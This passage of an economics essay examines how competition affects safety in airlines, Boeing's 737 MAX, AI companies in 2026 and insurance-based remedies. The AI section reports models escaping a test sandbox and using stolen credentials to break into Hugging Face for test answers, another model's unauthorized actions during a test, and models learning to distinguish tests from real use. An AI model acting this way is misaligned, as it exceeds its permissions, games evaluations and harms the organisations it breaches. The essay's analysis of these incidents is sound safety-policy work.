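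From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying was 1 in 870,000 flights on a group of 19 new airlines, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. But only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, in one accident each, and the rate was high because the new airlines carried few people. Most researchers who counted all accidents instead of deaths found that new airlines did no worse than established ones.

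Lower fares may also have saved lives by getting people to fly instead of drive. One estimate that Rose discusses is that this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. She thought that number implausibly large, but even a fifth of it would have exceeded the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any of the previous ten years. A study of the airline industry alone would miss this benefit of competition.

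Profits and safety are nevertheless linked. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, its accident rate the next year was about 7.4 percent lower. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that meant a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The link also appeared when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, so it can't just be that better-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer.

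The effect was strongest at the smaller airlines, and it was not clear that profits mattered at the largest. Rose suggested this might be because the FAA watches the largest airlines more closely, or because those airlines can raise money more easily in a bad year.

These results are compatible. By Rose's estimates, if competition had cut every airline's profit margin by 5 percentage points, there would have been about 5 percent more accidents and perhaps 15 percent more fatal ones. An effect that small would not be visible in the industry's totals while better aircraft and equipment were halving accidents. Competition may therefore have made flying somewhat less safe than it would otherwise have been, even though accidents fell.

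Later research complicates the link between profits and safety. Peter Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to an article from BYU, where he worked, accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, and became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that profits differed from the target, in either direction. Workplace injuries followed a similar pattern in Caskey and Ozel's study. If this is right, a company is most dangerous when a small saving would decide whether it meets a target, and low profits in themselves matter less.

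### What a crash costs an airline or a manufacturer

Passengers and investors punish an airline only mildly for a crash, even though airlines should be a good case for Klein and Leffler's reputation argument. Rose's review covers a study of 62 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985, which found that the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.5 percent, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars, within two days. Before deregulation in 1978, a crash had virtually no effect on bookings. Afterward, airlines that had a crash seem to have lost between 10 and 15 percent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, though that estimate rests on 13 accidents and is very uncertain. If the estimate is right, competition made passengers' reactions matter more, because they could now switch to another airline.

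Aircraft manufacturers suffered most when the regulator intervened. In May 1979 a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. Shares in its maker, McDonnell Douglas, fell about 10 percent in four days, and another 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Passengers did not avoid the aircraft once it was flying again. After another DC-10 crash in 1989, about a third of the passengers who would have booked a DC-10 avoided it for two weeks, but bookings were almost back to normal within two months. The FAA did not ground the aircraft that time, and the company's shares hardly moved. Rose therefore doubted that reputation was what kept manufacturers careful.

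### The Boeing 737 MAX

The same question came up forty years later, in a market with only two makers of large passenger jets. In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and by the following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was preparing to buy it. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but decided to fit new engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s, because that was quicker.

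The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down without pilot input. The software relied on a single sensor. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual and argued that pilots who already flew the 737 needed no simulator training, which saved its customers money. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they did need it. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died.

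In 2020, a US House committee blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's financial pressure to catch up with Airbus and on the FAA, which had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. The MAX is the clearest case in aviation of the race to release that Choi and colleagues modelled, because an airline that has trained its pilots and mechanics on one manufacturer's aircraft is likely to stay with it for decades.

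The usual safeguards failed for different reasons. Airlines are expert repeat buyers, but they couldn't judge software that Boeing hadn't told them about, and they also wanted to avoid the cost of training. They couldn't easily switch to Airbus, which had years of orders to fill. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the aircraft might have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let them keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Boeing's share price reached a record high in early March 2019, four months after the first crash and days before the second.

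Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and it stayed grounded for 20 months in the United States. The crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Grounding the aircraft after the first crash would have saved the 157 people who died in the second, and probably a good deal of Boeing's money.

### Where competition made things worse

Competition seems to have increased danger at Boeing and among banks exposed to new rivals. Rose's results suggest that it may also have increased danger modestly at smaller airlines. Reactors became safer after the move to competitive markets, and the airlines as a group continued to get safer. Fukushima shows that a company can neglect a known danger without any pressure from rivals. The number of competitors predicts these results poorly, since Boeing had one serious rival and the airlines had dozens.

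A better guide to competition's effect is how much a small lapse cost the company before any disaster. Reactor owners lost money every day that a fault kept a reactor closed, and the regulator could extend the closure. Competition strengthened their incentive to avoid faults. In banking, competition weakened the main restraint by reducing charter value, which gave owners a reason to care about small lapses when insured depositors didn't. Boeing's lapse cost it nothing until people died, while competition with Airbus made a quick release more valuable.

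Regulators mattered in nearly every case, but having one was not enough. TEPCO's regulator could close its plants, and Boeing's could ground its planes. The regulators that worked were independent of the company and willing to use their power over a lapse that had not yet hurt anyone, as at Peach Bottom. Small commuter airlines are further evidence that regulators matter. The FAA tightened its rules for them at about the time that competition arrived, and their passengers' risk of dying fell by more than half.

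Customers put less pressure on firms to be safe than the reputation argument implies. Air travellers came back within weeks, and airlines stuck with the 737. Because deposits were insured, depositors had no reason to punish risky banks.

### Small accidents and disasters that have never happened

Most of the reassuring evidence here comes from counting events common enough to count. Hausman acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that her study assumes it rises and falls with the smaller events. There are too few reactors to test that assumption. Utilities sold about half of the roughly 100 reactors in the United States, so ten years of running those would amount to about 500 reactor-years. If competition had made a meltdown ten times as likely, raising the yearly chance at each reactor from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, there would still have been a 61 percent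 chance of no meltdown at any of them in those ten years.

The rates of small and large accidents can also move in different directions. The new airlines of the 1980s had about as many accidents as the established ones but a much higher rate of passenger deaths. Workplace injury rates are an even weaker guide to catastrophes. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, managers were visiting the rig partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work.

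Frequent accidents also teach people how to prevent later ones. Investigators examine the wreckage of every crashed airliner, the FAA orders changes, and other airlines adopt them. Much of the fall in accidents since the 1950s came from this process, and competition did not stop it. An industry whose first disaster could be its last cannot learn this way. Even in aviation, the first 737 MAX crash showed what was wrong, but a second plane still crashed and killed the people on board.

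Evidence about small failures tells us most about large ones when the small failures can lead to the large ones. An emergency stop strains a reactor's equipment, so a plant with fewer of them probably has a lower risk of some kinds of meltdown. But Fukushima Daiichi's reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. A tsunami higher than any the plant had met in forty years of operation then destroyed them, and even a perfect record of ordinary maintenance would not have revealed that risk.

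## Examine how AI companies have behaved under pressure

No AI company has caused a catastrophe, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the kind of small accident that could lead to one. During a cybersecurity test, two of its models broke out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in search of the test's answers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

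The accident happened when OpenAI and its closest rival, Anthropic, had strong reasons to hurry. Both were reportedly preparing to go public. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. The two companies' earlier promises and their actions after the accident are useful evidence on whether rivalry makes companies careless, but this evidence covers a short time and comes mostly from the companies themselves.

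### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. One was that developers or states would race each other and release unsafe systems. The experts on average saw a 16.6 percent chance that, without new precautions, this would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. This risk tied for the highest average severity rating with dangerous AI capabilities, such as skill at deception or cyberattacks.

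The experts also considered a future in which companies and governments took practical precautions. They still gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but competition was not among them. The experts therefore seem to think precautions can reduce the danger from racing. These estimates are opinions, and the 24 risks overlap, so their probabilities cannot be added together.

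The panel thought AI developers and governments were most responsible for dealing with the risks, while AI users and the public were most exposed to them, which is the kind of externality Pigou described.

Evidence from the companies' own tests is limited too. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies took this precaution before anyone was hurt, but still released the models.

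### Promises that depend on rivals

Many AI companies publish a *safety framework*, a plan for managing the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025 and note that most such measures are voluntary. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both account for the possibility that rivals will be careless.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches a level of ability it calls High without adequate safeguards. At the next level, Critical, it promises safeguards even for models it doesn't plan to release. For example, if a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has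 worked out what safeguards are needed.

OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post announcing this version, that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

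There is a reasonable argument for this when the danger is misuse. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would stop nine in ten people who tried to build a weapon with its model. If a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, those people can use it instead, and OpenAI's safeguards prevent very little.

The argument fails when the danger is that a company loses control of its own model. If two companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of this every year, the yearly chance that it happens to at least one of them is almost 2 in 1,000. OpenAI can still halve its own share of that risk, however careless the other company is. And if every company promises only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, standards can fall a long way without anyone breaking a promise.

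Anthropic changed its promises more fundamentally. Its earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that Anthropic cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

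Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go well beyond its own unconditional promises when AI can do the work of a top research team. It recommends that any company with such a model make a strong case that even thieves backed by a leading state could not use it to cause a catastrophe. For itself, it promises ambitious security research, thorough logs of its AI development, and published risk reports that outsiders review. It has also committed to staying in line with the recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model behave similarly when the hazard is in the middle range, each holding back as long as the other does.

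Anthropic loosened its promise to pause dangerous AI development because it expected competitive pressure. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, had not yet arisen.

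The old promise was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, points out that earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments that Anthropic abandoned. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* takes a milder view. The research group would rather companies were honest about their constraints than kept promises on paper that they would not follow, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

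Anthropic's rewrite is good evidence that competition weakens companies' promises, because Anthropic itself gives competition as the reason. It is weaker evidence about their conduct, because a company can loosen a promise and still take as much care as before.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of competing AI companies published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said they needed government help because every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration.

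*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, includes the letter's full text and gives a count of 1,224 signatures. Senior signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Only a small minority of staff signed it. According to one count that thezvi quotes, the signers made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff.

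They also disagreed about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down for humanity to survive, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, mentioned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems.

People who work at these companies know the pressure firsthand, but the claim that no company can slow down alone also gives their employers an excuse not to try. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, makes a harsher accusation, that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win regulation that only it could easily comply with. Amodei replied, Kahn reports, that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt smaller companies or less capable models.

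The claim is too strong if it means that a lab achieves nothing by slowing down alone. In Gan's model, a lab that does so achieves about a quarter of the safety benefit of a common rule. And within five weeks of the letter, both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had paused some of their training.

### When companies slowed down anyway

OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the break-in. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. These pauses suggest that competition doesn't force companies to ignore a widely known accident. They are weaker evidence of how companies respond to dangers that have not yet become apparent.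 An OpenAI researcher known as Roon welcomed the pauses but wanted the next one to come before anybody lost control of a model.

OpenAI also put some of its largest training runs on hold, and they had not resumed by mid-August. One reason was that an unreleased model called Astra posed a Critical cybersecurity risk under the company's own framework. OpenAI had written the relevant rule sixteen months earlier, when following it required no sacrifice, and still followed it, at least in part, when doing so was expensive.

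The weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself when a model counts as Critical. Outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face break-in might already have reached that threshold, and by the end of July OpenAI had not said whether it had.

Anthropic probably gave up more by withholding its Mythos model from general release from February to June. In April it revealed that the model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades in widely used software, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei later wrote that by holding the model back, Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes this, though it is otherwise scathing about the company.

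A company that holds back a release can keep using the model itself, so the delay doesn't necessarily slow its research. Companies also don't choose every delay. In the summer the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under export controls, which took them off the market for several weeks, and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Neither delay shows that the company was being careful.

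### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic announced its best-known delay on November 30. It had postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that the company wanted better alignment and better security against theft of the model, and that no incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

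Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reached a very different figure. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 6 percent of the six weeks, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is small mainly because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its other research continues.

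Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a company can lose customers by releasing a model late even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. The 2 to 3 day figure also doesn't account for what Anthropic does with the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws. If this work prevents the theft of a model, it could matter far more than the 2 to 3 days.

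Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. This sounds smaller but may slow AI more, because the wait recurs with every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

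All these delays are far shorter than the extra year in Gan's model, and even that year left the chance of catastrophe close to one in two. Anthropic's actions show that a leading company can exercise some restraint in the middle of a race, but not that it can exercise enough to make catastrophe unlikely.

### What customers and employees can see

Competition could reward the more careful company if buyers could tell which one that was. The summer's accidents would not have helped them much, because the two companies explained them in similar ways. Both partly blamed training that rewards a model for reaching a goal, which can teach it to cheat or do harm to reach it.

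A business can check for the everyday version of this problem by giving several companies' models the same hundred tasks and counting how often each one cheats. In Tsoy's model, competition should reduce frequent, measurable errors like these. But a customer cannot run the same check on unreleased models, such as one of the two behind the July break-in.

For those models, outsiders depend on what the company publishes and whom it lets in. In a post on Amodei's essay, thezvi finds the risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google valuable, partly because they reveal things that embarrass the companies. But thezvi also argues that a company could easily meet the requirements with a report that revealed little. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. According to thezvi, they have not fully delivered it, partly to protect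 trade secrets.

Openness can also count against a company. A lab that reports its accidents will look more dangerous to customers than one that has just as many but doesn't report them, unless outsiders can check both.

Employees see much more than customers do, and AI companies compete fiercely for them. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can provide some of the discipline that Klein and Leffler expected from customers, because a researcher can notice a neglected safety programme and leave years before an accident.

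This rests on Amodei's word, and thezvi suspects that some recruits praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The pressure will also be weak at a company whose staff care less. Many people from Anthropic and OpenAI signed the letter, but thezvi noted that xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

### Telling restraint from publicity

Nolan reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the summer's pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. A company can call any quiet month a pause, but a slowdown is harder to fake if the company names the date or rule in advance, outsiders can check it, and the company visibly gives something up.

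| Action | Date or rule set in advance | Who could check it | Cost that outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | No end date | Customers, once they knew the model existed | Months without general sales |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause training after the summer's accidents | No | Mainly the companies | Little |
| OpenAI puts its largest training runs on hold | Rule published in April 2025 | Mainly OpenAI | Little |
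| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | Original date not published | Mainly Anthropic | Little so far |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for capabilities research | Yes | Evaluators with enough access | Little so far |

Mythos involved the most visible sacrifice, and OpenAI's hold most plausibly followed a rule set in advance. None of the five cases is strong in every column.

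The six-week delay is especially hard to judge. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. Anthropic also released new models in September and November, so customers have not had to wait for anything yet. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

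Outsiders have some reason to believe Anthropic about the delay. The company had already mentioned it in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that something moved. Another commenter expects that an employee would speak up if the delay were fake. But Anthropic itself has asked for stronger evidence than this. According to Scientific American, when the company called in June for a way to slow or pause AI worldwide, it said there would have to be a credible way to show that the leading labs had slowed.

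A visible cost is also an imperfect sign, because some of the best precautions are cheap. Since the summer, OpenAI has had a monitoring system that alerts its safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by a model, and automatically pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. This system may prevent more harm than a long, expensive pause in which the company fixes nothing.

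Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. It could make this commitment a much better test by publishing its security standard beforehand and letting an outside evaluator report whether it has met it. Otherwise, if training starts on time, outsiders will not know whether the security was good enough or Anthropic no longer wanted to wait.

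## Make companies pay for the risk or insure it

A company that chooses its own precautions can also drop them, and outsiders may not notice. A government can instead leave companies free to compete but make careless ones pay more than careful ones, through strict liability, bonds posted in advance, compulsory insurance or a tax on risk. Of these, only insurance and the tax could make the company in the running example buy its $200 million programme.

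### What each remedy repairs

Strict liability, under which even a careful company pays for the harm it causes, helps victims who have no way to find out what happened inside a laboratory or a control room. Trout notes that it also gives liability insurers more reason to prevent accidents, whereas under a negligence rule they can cut their losses by helping customers avoid blame in court. But a company still can't pay more than it owns, so the programme saves the company with $10 billion only $5 million a year.

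A *bond* is money that a company deposits with a regulator before it starts dangerous work, and gets back if it leaves no damage behind. A company short of cash can buy a surety bond, which is an insurer's promise to pay the regulator instead. Bonds stop owners from taking the money out of a company before it has to pay for damage, or from moving the dangerous work to a subsidiary that owns very little. If a subsidiary has $500 million and the law shields its parent, the programme is worth $250,000 a year to the owners. If the parent first had to deposit $5 billion, the programme would be worth $2.75 million a year. Bonds work best for costs that are known in advance, such as sealing an old well. They can't fully cover a $1 trillion catastrophe, because nobody can deposit that much.

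Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for losses larger than its assets. If the law required $200 billion of cover and the premium equalled the expected payout, the company would pay $200 million a year at a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident and $100 million at 1 in 2,000. By reducing the chance from the first figure to the second, the programme would save the company $100 million a year in premiums. That is twenty times what liability alone saves it, but half of what the programme costs. At about $400 billion of cover, the programme would pay for itself. Insurance also helps with short-termism, because the company has to pay the premium every year, even if its chief executive plans to leave in four.

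A *tax on risk* would charge the company its expected loss every year. The tax would be $1 billion without the programme and $500 million with it, so the company would buy the programme even if the tax were only 40 percent of the expected loss. The company would need only enough income to pay the tax, not $1 trillion. Under the full tax, it would close if it earned less than about $647 million a year before safety and accident costs, and below that level it does more harm than good. The tax is harder to set than a tax on smoke because an inspector can measure smoke but would have to estimate the probability of an accident.

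| Remedy | What the programme saves the company a year | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5 million | Victims' difficulty in proving carelessness |
| $5 billion bond for a $500 million subsidiary | $2.75 million | Owners' ability to keep money out of reach |
| $200 billion of compulsory insurance | $100 million | Part of the loss beyond the company's assets, and short-termism |
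| $400 billion of compulsory insurance | $200 million | More of the same loss |
| Tax equal to the expected loss | $500 million | The whole loss to others, if the estimate is right |

### Insurance prices safety only if the insurer can see it

The insurance figures assume that the insurer knows whether the company has the programme. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) describes two extremes. If an insurer can observe all of a company's precautions, the premium falls as the risk falls, and the company takes as much care as society would want. If the insurer can observe none of them, careful and careless companies pay the same premium, so no company gains by being careful. The premium then works like an entry fee, which drives out businesses that aren't worth the danger but doesn't make the others safer.

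Insurers also charge more than the expected loss, which strengthens the incentive. If they charged 2.7 times the expected loss, as investors in catastrophe bonds have, the programme would save $270 million a year on $200 billion of cover, and would pay for itself once cover reached about $148 billion. But such high premiums would also close some businesses whose benefits exceed their risks.

### Oil wells and fuel tanks

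Oil and gas producers are supposed to seal their wells with cement when production ends, because an open well can pollute groundwater. Many producers are small, and some went out of business without sealing their wells, leaving the state to do it.

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond. Producers had to comply when they renewed their yearly licences, between March 2002 and February 2003, on dates that depended on when they had first applied. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) therefore compares the output during that year of producers that already had bonds with that of similar producers that did not yet need them.

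About 16 percent of producers left the industry that year, compared with the usual 10 percent, according to Boomhower's online appendix. Among the smallest fifth, 28 percent left. Output fell by about 5 percent at the smaller producers that remained, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

Pollution fell too. Before the rule, producers leaving the industry abandoned about 8 unsealed wells for every 100 leases they had operated. Afterward, they abandoned about 2.5. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) points out that small drillers accounted for this drop, while large ones hardly changed, as one would expect if bankruptcy had been protecting the small ones.

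Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69 percent, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figures are weaker evidence because they cover the whole state, so Boomhower could not tell whether the improvement came from the companies the rule affected. They also start from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before anyone had to comply.

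The rule did not solve the problem of abandoned wells. Texas has a record backlog of more than 11,000, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so sealing them all could cost $220 million to $2 billion. Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) describes research in four states, including Texas, which found that large companies transfer low-value wells to smaller, less profitable companies. If a bond requirement doesn't grow with the number of old wells a company takes on, large companies can still use these transfers to pass on the cost of sealing wells.

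Underground fuel tanks at petrol stations provide a second test. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, found that leaks fell in states that made tank owners buy private insurance. They argue that fines fail because small companies go bankrupt instead of paying, and that safety rules fail because regulators can't inspect everyone. Regulators can check whether an owner has insurance much more easily than they can inspect the tanks.

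Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that underground fuel tanks leaked less when safer tanks were cheaper to insure. From the late 1980s, federal rules required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan and several of its neighbours set up state funds that charged the same to cover a rusty steel tank as a new fibreglass one. Michigan closed its fund in the mid-1990s after it ran out of money, so owners there had to buy private insurance, which was cheaper for safer tanks. The share of tanks that leaked then fell by more than 20 percent relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds, which meant about 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and saved some $400 million in cleanup costs.

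These studies are good evidence that compulsory cover makes small companies more careful about common accidents. An insurer can see how old a tank is and use data from thousands of leaks a year to set a price. An insurer covering a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion accident would have neither advantage.

### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States has insured one catastrophic risk since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Electricity companies had been unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not provide it. The Act made cover compulsory and capped what the industry would have to pay, in several layers:

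- The owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.
- If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains. With 95 reactors in the pool, this adds about $15 billion.
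- If a court finds that even this may not be enough, owners can be charged up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
- The total is about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Congress has promised only to decide whether to provide more relief.

The private layer gives owners a financial reason to be careful. Trout writes that the insurers, who formed a single pool, send engineers to inspect each plant and add a surcharge if they find problems. The insurers' ratings tend to agree with those of the regulator and of INPO, the industry's own inspectors. In 1981, researchers inferred from the premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government study had estimated once in 20,000. A later review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

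The shared layer gives owners much less reason to be careful with their own plants, because a company whose reactor melts down pays the same $158 million per reactor as everyone else. The owner of a single reactor gets only one ninety-fifth of the saving from making it safer. But because all owners would have to pay for an accident at any plant, they have a reason to inspect each other.

The Act's critics call the cap a subsidy. The Congressional Budget Office agreed in 2008, but estimated that the subsidy was probably less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new reactor. It defined the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for cover up to the cap. Grist cites a much higher estimate by the US Energy Information Administration of about $30 million per reactor a year in 1991 dollars, or nearly $4 per megawatt-hour for a 1,000-megawatt reactor running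 90 percent of the time. The estimates depend on how likely a severe accident is and how much damage it would do, and nobody knows either with much confidence. Cleanup and compensation at Fukushima have cost more than $100 billion, and the American scheme would have covered less than a sixth of that.

The cap is clearly a subsidy compared with full insurance. Without the Act, though, an owner would have been liable only up to its assets, and few owners could have paid $16 billion, so victims are probably better off with the Act than with unlimited liability and a bankrupt company. An article published by the Cato Institute in 2002 warned that the textbook argument against the cap only appears easy to win. The strongest objection is that the Act lets companies build reactors that would not be worth their full risk.

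### Insurance for AI companies

Trout reports that in 2025 few insurance policies mentioned AI, though brokers expected existing ones to cover most of the harm seen so far, such as false information or copyright violations. More insurers were excluding AI, and Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. Almost all policies already excluded failures of critical infrastructure, acts of war, and nuclear or radiological harm. AI companies therefore had almost no insurance against catastrophes.

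Trout concluded that the largest technology companies could easily survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that any company can insure, but that many startups might go bankrupt. Trout considered limited assets a smaller problem for the AI industry than the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that rivals can copy. That conclusion fits a $20 billion accident but not a $1 trillion one, which would have cost more than the net assets of any AI company at the time.

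An insurer that covers every company in an industry gains when any of them becomes safer, so it has reason to pay for safety research that no single company would fund. American car insurers, for example, jointly finance an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

Trout proposes that the few companies building the most advanced AI should have to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes, including attacks with biological or chemical weapons. They could not use a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the money would never leave the group. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell much more than $500 million, so the government would encourage the AI companies to form a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. If the companies didn't form one, the government would make existing insurers form a pool, as insurers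 had for nuclear power.

If the premium equalled the expected loss, the $200 million programme would save the company in the example only $1 million a year on $2 billion of cover. Insurers told Trout that for a few hundred million dollars of cover, they would charge 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout each year, or $30 million to $50 million for $500 million of cover. Even if the programme halved that premium, it would save at most $25 million a year. Trout's scheme would therefore have to work mainly through the insurer's inspections and requirements, rather than through the premium.

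### Damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the victim could win punitive damages in addition to compensation for the harm. The punitive damages would reflect the larger risk the company took. Suing after a catastrophe might not work, because the company might no longer exist or the courts might no longer function.

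The award should equal the yearly expected loss from the catastrophe divided by the yearly number of near misses. Suppose the company in the example has a near miss once every five years on average. An award of $5 billion each time would cost it $1 billion a year, the same as the full expected loss. If the programme halved the chance of both near misses and catastrophes, it would save the company $500 million a year. But if a near miss happened only once in fifty years, the award would have to be $50 billion, and the company has only $10 billion in assets. The method works fully for this company only if near misses happen at least once a decade.

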